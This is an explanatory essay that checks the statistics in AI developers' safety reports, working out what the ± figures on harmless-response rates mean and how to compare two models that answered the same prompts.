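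### One figure per model

Anthropic tested single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It measured the harmless response rate, which is the share of responses that don't help with the requested harm, or 100% minus the unsafe rate. It measured this rate both without a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message), as when developers reach the model directly, and with the system prompt used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website.

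| Model | Harmless rate, no system prompt | Harmless rate, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (±0.16) | 98.54% (±0.14) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (±0.15) | 99.20% (±0.07) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (±0.21) | 99.54% (±0.07) |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (±0.20) | Not available there |

The table and its caption don't define the figures after the ± signs. The card refers readers to the earlier system card for Claude Opus 5 for its methods. In that earlier card, Anthropic judged Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on the same kinds of tests. Anthropic notes that the older models' rates differ from those in earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates". This suggests that Anthropic ran all five models on the current version of the test, although the card doesn't explicitly confirm that they answered identical prompts.

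Fable 5.1's harmless rate is 1.67 points below Opus 5's without a system prompt, but 0.99 points above it on claude.ai. Both gaps are larger than the published uncertainties can easily explain, so which model looks safer depends on the setting.

Most of the 1.67-point gap comes from requests about illegal substances. If the 16 policy areas were equally large, the gap in that one area would be more than 13 points. Anthropic explains that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details, such as how to make an injection safer. The grading was deliberately conservative and counted many of these responses as harmful even when they discouraged drug use. Because the gap is so uneven across areas, the average depends heavily on how many prompts each area contributes. A standard error can't reflect that dependence if the mix of areas is fixed.

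### What the plus-or-minus figures could mean

A ± figure could be one standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval, which is about twice as large. The election test's figures can be checked because the number of prompts is stated. Mythos 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.67% of the 300 harmful prompts, or all but one, so the standard error is 1/300, or 0.33 points. The published figure is ±0.66, which matches a 95% interval based on the t-distribution (1.97 × 0.33). On the 300 harmless election prompts, Fable 5 refused 0.67%, or two prompts, on claude.ai. The same formula gives ±0.93, which also matches the published figure.

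This agreement suggests that the election figures are 95% half-widths, but it doesn't establish how Anthropic calculated them or whether the other tests use the same method. The normal approximation also fails here, as Bowyer and colleagues warn. The interval for Mythos 5.1 extends above 100%, and models with no failures have no interval, although a Wilson interval for them would run from 98.7% to 100%. Mythos 5.1 failed one prompt that the models with perfect scores passed. This is no evidence of a difference, because McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 1 when two models disagree on only one prompt.

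Another clue comes from longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which a Claude model plays the user. The ± figures there match what 50 or 100 independent conversations would give:

| Model | Appropriate response rate | Conversations assumed | 95% half-width if they were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14) | 50 | 14 |
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 50 | 14 |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | 50 | 14 |
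| Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 100 | 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 100 | 10 |

Anthropic may have tested Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both with and without thinking. That would explain the larger number for these models, since the card combines the two modes when users can choose between them.

Treating these conversations as independent is a strong assumption, because one specification can produce many of them. Anthropic's experts write each specification, which sets out the simulated user's persona, aims and tactics. In a similar test of influence operations, Anthropic generated ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If the suicide test had the same structure, its 50 conversations would come from five scenarios. With a correlation of 0.3 between conversations from the same scenario, the half-width would be about 27 points instead of 14. Five scenarios would also be far too few to estimate a clustered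 standard error reliably.

The same arithmetic turns up something odd in the main table of harmful requests. If a ± figure is a 95% half-width and the answers are independent, the number of answers is about

1.96² × p(1 − p) / (half-width)²

where p is the harmless rate. Without a system prompt, this gives about 53,000 answers for Opus 5, 55,000 for Sonnet 5, 26,000 for Fable 5 and 27,000 for Mythos 5. For Fable 5.1 it gives only 3,600. A smaller test is an unlikely explanation, because the results for disordered eating, one of the 16 policy areas, imply about 1,700 answers from Fable 5.1 and 1,800 from Fable 5. With 26,000 answers, Fable 5.1's half-width would be ±0.27 instead of ±0.73.

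Anthropic may have calculated that figure differently, for example by treating translations of a request as one cluster, or it may be a misprint. If seven translations of each request always drew the same verdict, clustering them would multiply the variance by seven, which is close to the discrepancy. But Fable 5.1's figure on claude.ai shows no such increase. The published table doesn't include enough information to explain the discrepancy, and the five ± figures may not all mean the same thing.

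### Working back from two published rates

The results for disordered eating show how much these unknowns can matter. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 gave harmless responses to 95.69% (±0.96) of the risky requests, while its predecessor, Mythos 5, did so for 97.88% (±0.66). Anthropic describes the two models as performing comparably. The harmless rate fell by 2.19 points, so the unsafe rate roughly doubled, from 2.12% to 4.31%.

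Miller's formula for a paired difference works for half-widths as well as standard errors. If the two models' results are uncorrelated, the half-width of the difference is √(0.96² + 0.66²), or 1.16 points. If their correlation r is 0.5, the half-width is 0.85 points. The card doesn't give r, so readers have to try several values.

| Assumptions | 95% interval for the change in harmless rate (points) |
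|---|---|
| ± is a 95% half-width, no correlation between models | −3.4 to −1.0 |
| ± is a 95% half-width, r = 0.5 | −3.0 to −1.3 |
| ± is one standard error, no correlation between models | −4.5 to 0.1 |
| ± is one standard error, r = 0.5 | −3.9 to −0.5 |
| ± is a 95% half-width that ignored translations, no correlation between models | −4.5 to 0.1 |

If the ± figures are correct 95% half-widths, the fall is significant for any possible r, even a negative one. If they are standard errors, the fall is significant only if r is above about 0.1. The last row assumes that each request appears in all seven languages, that the published figures treat the translations as independent, and that results for any two translations of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then four times what the published figures imply, and the interval just includes zero.

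Readers can calculate the size of the fall from the two rates, and can put limits on its standard error if they assume what ± means. To calculate the actual standard error, they would need the results for each prompt, or the correlation between the models along with a label that identifies translations of the same request. They also can't tell how many prompts got worse and how many got better. A net fall of 2.19 points could come from a few new failures or from many new failures and nearly as many improvements.

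Suppose someone at Anthropic did analyze the raw data with prompt fixed effects and unit-level clustering. If both models answered each prompt once, this method would halve the estimated variance, and the usual software adjustment would correct it. The adjustment could fall short in a comparison between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. On the election test, Opus 5 refused 0.17% of the 300 harmless prompts. That is half a prompt, which suggests that Opus 5 answered each prompt twice, once in each thinking mode, and refused once. With two answers per prompt from Opus 5 and one from Fable 5.1, the unit-clustered variance would be 5/9 of the pair-clustered variance. The adjustment would multiply it by about 1.5, bringing it to 83% of the correct value. The wrong method would therefore raise the false positive rate only from 5% to about 7%.

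### Differences "within the margin of error"

A system card may compare the models' separate intervals instead of giving an interval for the difference. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card describes that model's election results as slightly lower than Opus 5's "but within the margin of error". The card's executive summary doesn't specify whether the margin of error refers to overlapping intervals or to a test of the difference.

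In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic uses the same phrase for conversations about child safety. The new model responded appropriately in 84% (±6) of them and Mythos 5 in 89% (±5), so the separate intervals overlap. If the ± figures are 95% half-widths, an unpaired interval for the 5-point fall runs from about −12.8 to 2.8 points. But the models faced similar conversations, so their results are probably correlated, and the fall would be statistically significant if the correlation were above about 0.6.

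Conversations are harder to match than single prompts because the simulated user reacts to what each model writes, so two models that start from the same specification soon have different conversations. The models' scores are then best paired by specification, with each model's score averaged over all its conversations from that specification. The correlation between the two models' averages might be high if some simulated users are much more persuasive than others.

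Relying on whether confidence intervals overlap is a cautious mistake when a developer wants to show that a new model is safer, but it could hide a real decline when the developer is checking whether the model has become less safe. The Fable 5.1 comparisons are mostly checks for such a decline.

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo argues that most error bars in AI companies' charts show one standard error on each side, often without a label. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of including the true value, but many viewers assume it almost certainly does. Arawjo recommends clearly labeled 95% intervals with edges that fade, so viewers don't treat them as sharp limits.

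That would help readers judge a single model's score, but it wouldn't solve the problem of comparing two models that share prompts, as the p-values below show. These p-values are for two models with equal standard errors whose error bars just touch.

| Type of error bar | Unrelated lists of prompts | Same prompts, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error on each side | 0.16 | 0.046 |
| 95% interval | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

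When two models answer unrelated prompts, a gap between their standard-error bars is weak evidence that they differ. When they answer the same prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the bars happen to separate close to the usual 5% significance threshold. If the bars show 95% intervals instead, requiring a gap between them is far too strict a test. A developer who wants readers to compare two models should plot the difference between them with its own interval.

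Arawjo also quotes the label "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" from Anthropic's recent benchmark charts. He points out that it leaves unclear whether the bars show standard errors or confidence intervals. The words "within problems" also leave unclear whether Anthropic resampled whole problems or only the answers to each one, and so whether the bars include uncertainty from the choice of problems.

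### Averaging over thinking modes

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.1 show how sharing prompts affects an average. On harmful requests in English, the model's harmless rate was 98.45% (±0.46) with standard thinking and 99.06% (±0.36) with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The overall rate was 98.76% (±0.29).

The overall rate is the average of the two. Its ± figure equals ½ × √(0.46² + 0.36²), the formula for averaging two independent results. But if both modes of the model answered the same prompts, their results are probably correlated, which makes their average less precise and the difference between them more precise. If the correlation r were 0.5, the overall figure should be ±0.36 instead of ±0.29. Anthropic may still have used a formula that accounts for correlation, since it would also give ±0.29 if the prompts were separate or the answers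 uncorrelated.

The difference between the two modes is 0.61 points in favor of extended thinking. If the ± figures are 95% half-widths, the unpaired interval is 0.03 to 1.19 points, which barely excludes zero. With a correlation of 0.5, the paired interval would be 0.19 to 1.03 points. The same correlation would make one published interval too narrow and the unpaired interval that a reader calculates for the difference too wide.

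### Other developers and outside evaluators

In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz quotes a test on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, compared with 99.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking and 97.1% for GPT-5.2-Thinking. He complains that OpenAI doesn't say exactly what the test measures, and he doubts that a realistic test would produce a score as high as 99.8%.

If every result is pass or fail and all count equally, a score of 99.8% requires at least about 400 results, because one failure among fewer results would give a lower score. With 400 separate prompts, the fall of 3.5 points from GPT-5.4-Thinking to GPT-5.5 would be about 3.6 unpaired standard errors, which is clearly significant. But if the 400 results were ten attempts at each of 40 prompts, a correlation of about 0.3 between attempts at the same prompt would be enough to make the fall inconclusive in an unpaired test.

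Outside evaluations don't necessarily check the safety rates that developers report. METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to test whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. METR let Anthropic review and edit the summary before approving the final text. The evaluation is useful evidence about capabilities, but it can't confirm or correct the harmless rates in Anthropic's card.

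Arawjo found that METR's charts of how long a task AI models can complete were the only ones he had come across with clearly labeled 95% intervals. By contrast, he notes, Google DeepMind reported standard errors for a mathematics system, Scale AI published a ± figure described only as a "range" on its leaderboard, and Epoch AI labeled its error bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. His examples come from his own reading rather than a systematic search, and most concern capabilities.

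### How often researchers report uncertainty at all

The best systematic evidence covers papers that introduce new tests. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language conferences. They narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword, then used a language model to screen out all but 522, which 29 experts read. They kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a test for language models.

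Only 16.0% of the 445 papers (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, repeats the figure with this full definition. Arawjo shortens the definition to papers that "conducted any statistical tests", as Bean and colleagues do in their own recommendations. The full definition is broader, since a paper could qualify by reporting a standard deviation without running a statistical test. The three works share one source for the figure, so they don't confirm each other.

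At most 16% of the papers used a paired analysis with the right clusters, and the true share could be much lower. Bean and colleagues didn't record whether an interval applied to one model or to a difference, or whether it included uncertainty from the choice of questions. In a worked example, they credit the mathematics test GSM8K for model comparisons "over multiple runs with standard deviations". Those standard deviations leave out uncertainty from the choice of questions, as do the intervals that Dherin and colleagues calculated.

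They also examined how researchers choose test questions, which matters because the argument for clustering by prompt treats the prompts as a sample. Only 7.0% of the papers relied entirely on random sampling, and another 10.1% used it for part of the test. About 39% relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to obtain. For most of these tests, a paired interval would therefore need a looser justification, that the prompts resemble others the same writers might have produced. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers state which population a test is meant to represent before they draw conclusions from a difference in scores.

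These numbers have limits. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). Only 8.1% of the 445 papers were about alignment, so safety tests could have a better or worse record than average. Bean and colleagues also warn that their search misses tests that companies release without peer review, including most of those in system cards. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, when Miller's guidance was new or hadn't yet appeared. The more recent *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* describes the adoption of statistical methods as still "uneven", but its abstract gives no new count.

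### Why a few reports can't rule the error out

None of the five documents halves the variance, but this is weak evidence about other reports. Three of the five are Anthropic's and a fourth is about an Anthropic model. Even if they were a random sample of safety reports, finding no cases would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with the error occurring in up to 45% of all reports. If twenty reports had been sampled and none contained the error, the limit would still be 14%. A developer could also use a regression internally to decide whether a model had improved, then publish only the two rates.

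De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar could count the error in economics because published field experiments usually include regression tables and state the level of clustering. A similar count for AI safety would require reports to include the standard error of the difference between two models, the number of completions per prompt, any fixed effects, the clusters and the software adjustment. None of the safety comparisons in the five documents includes that information.
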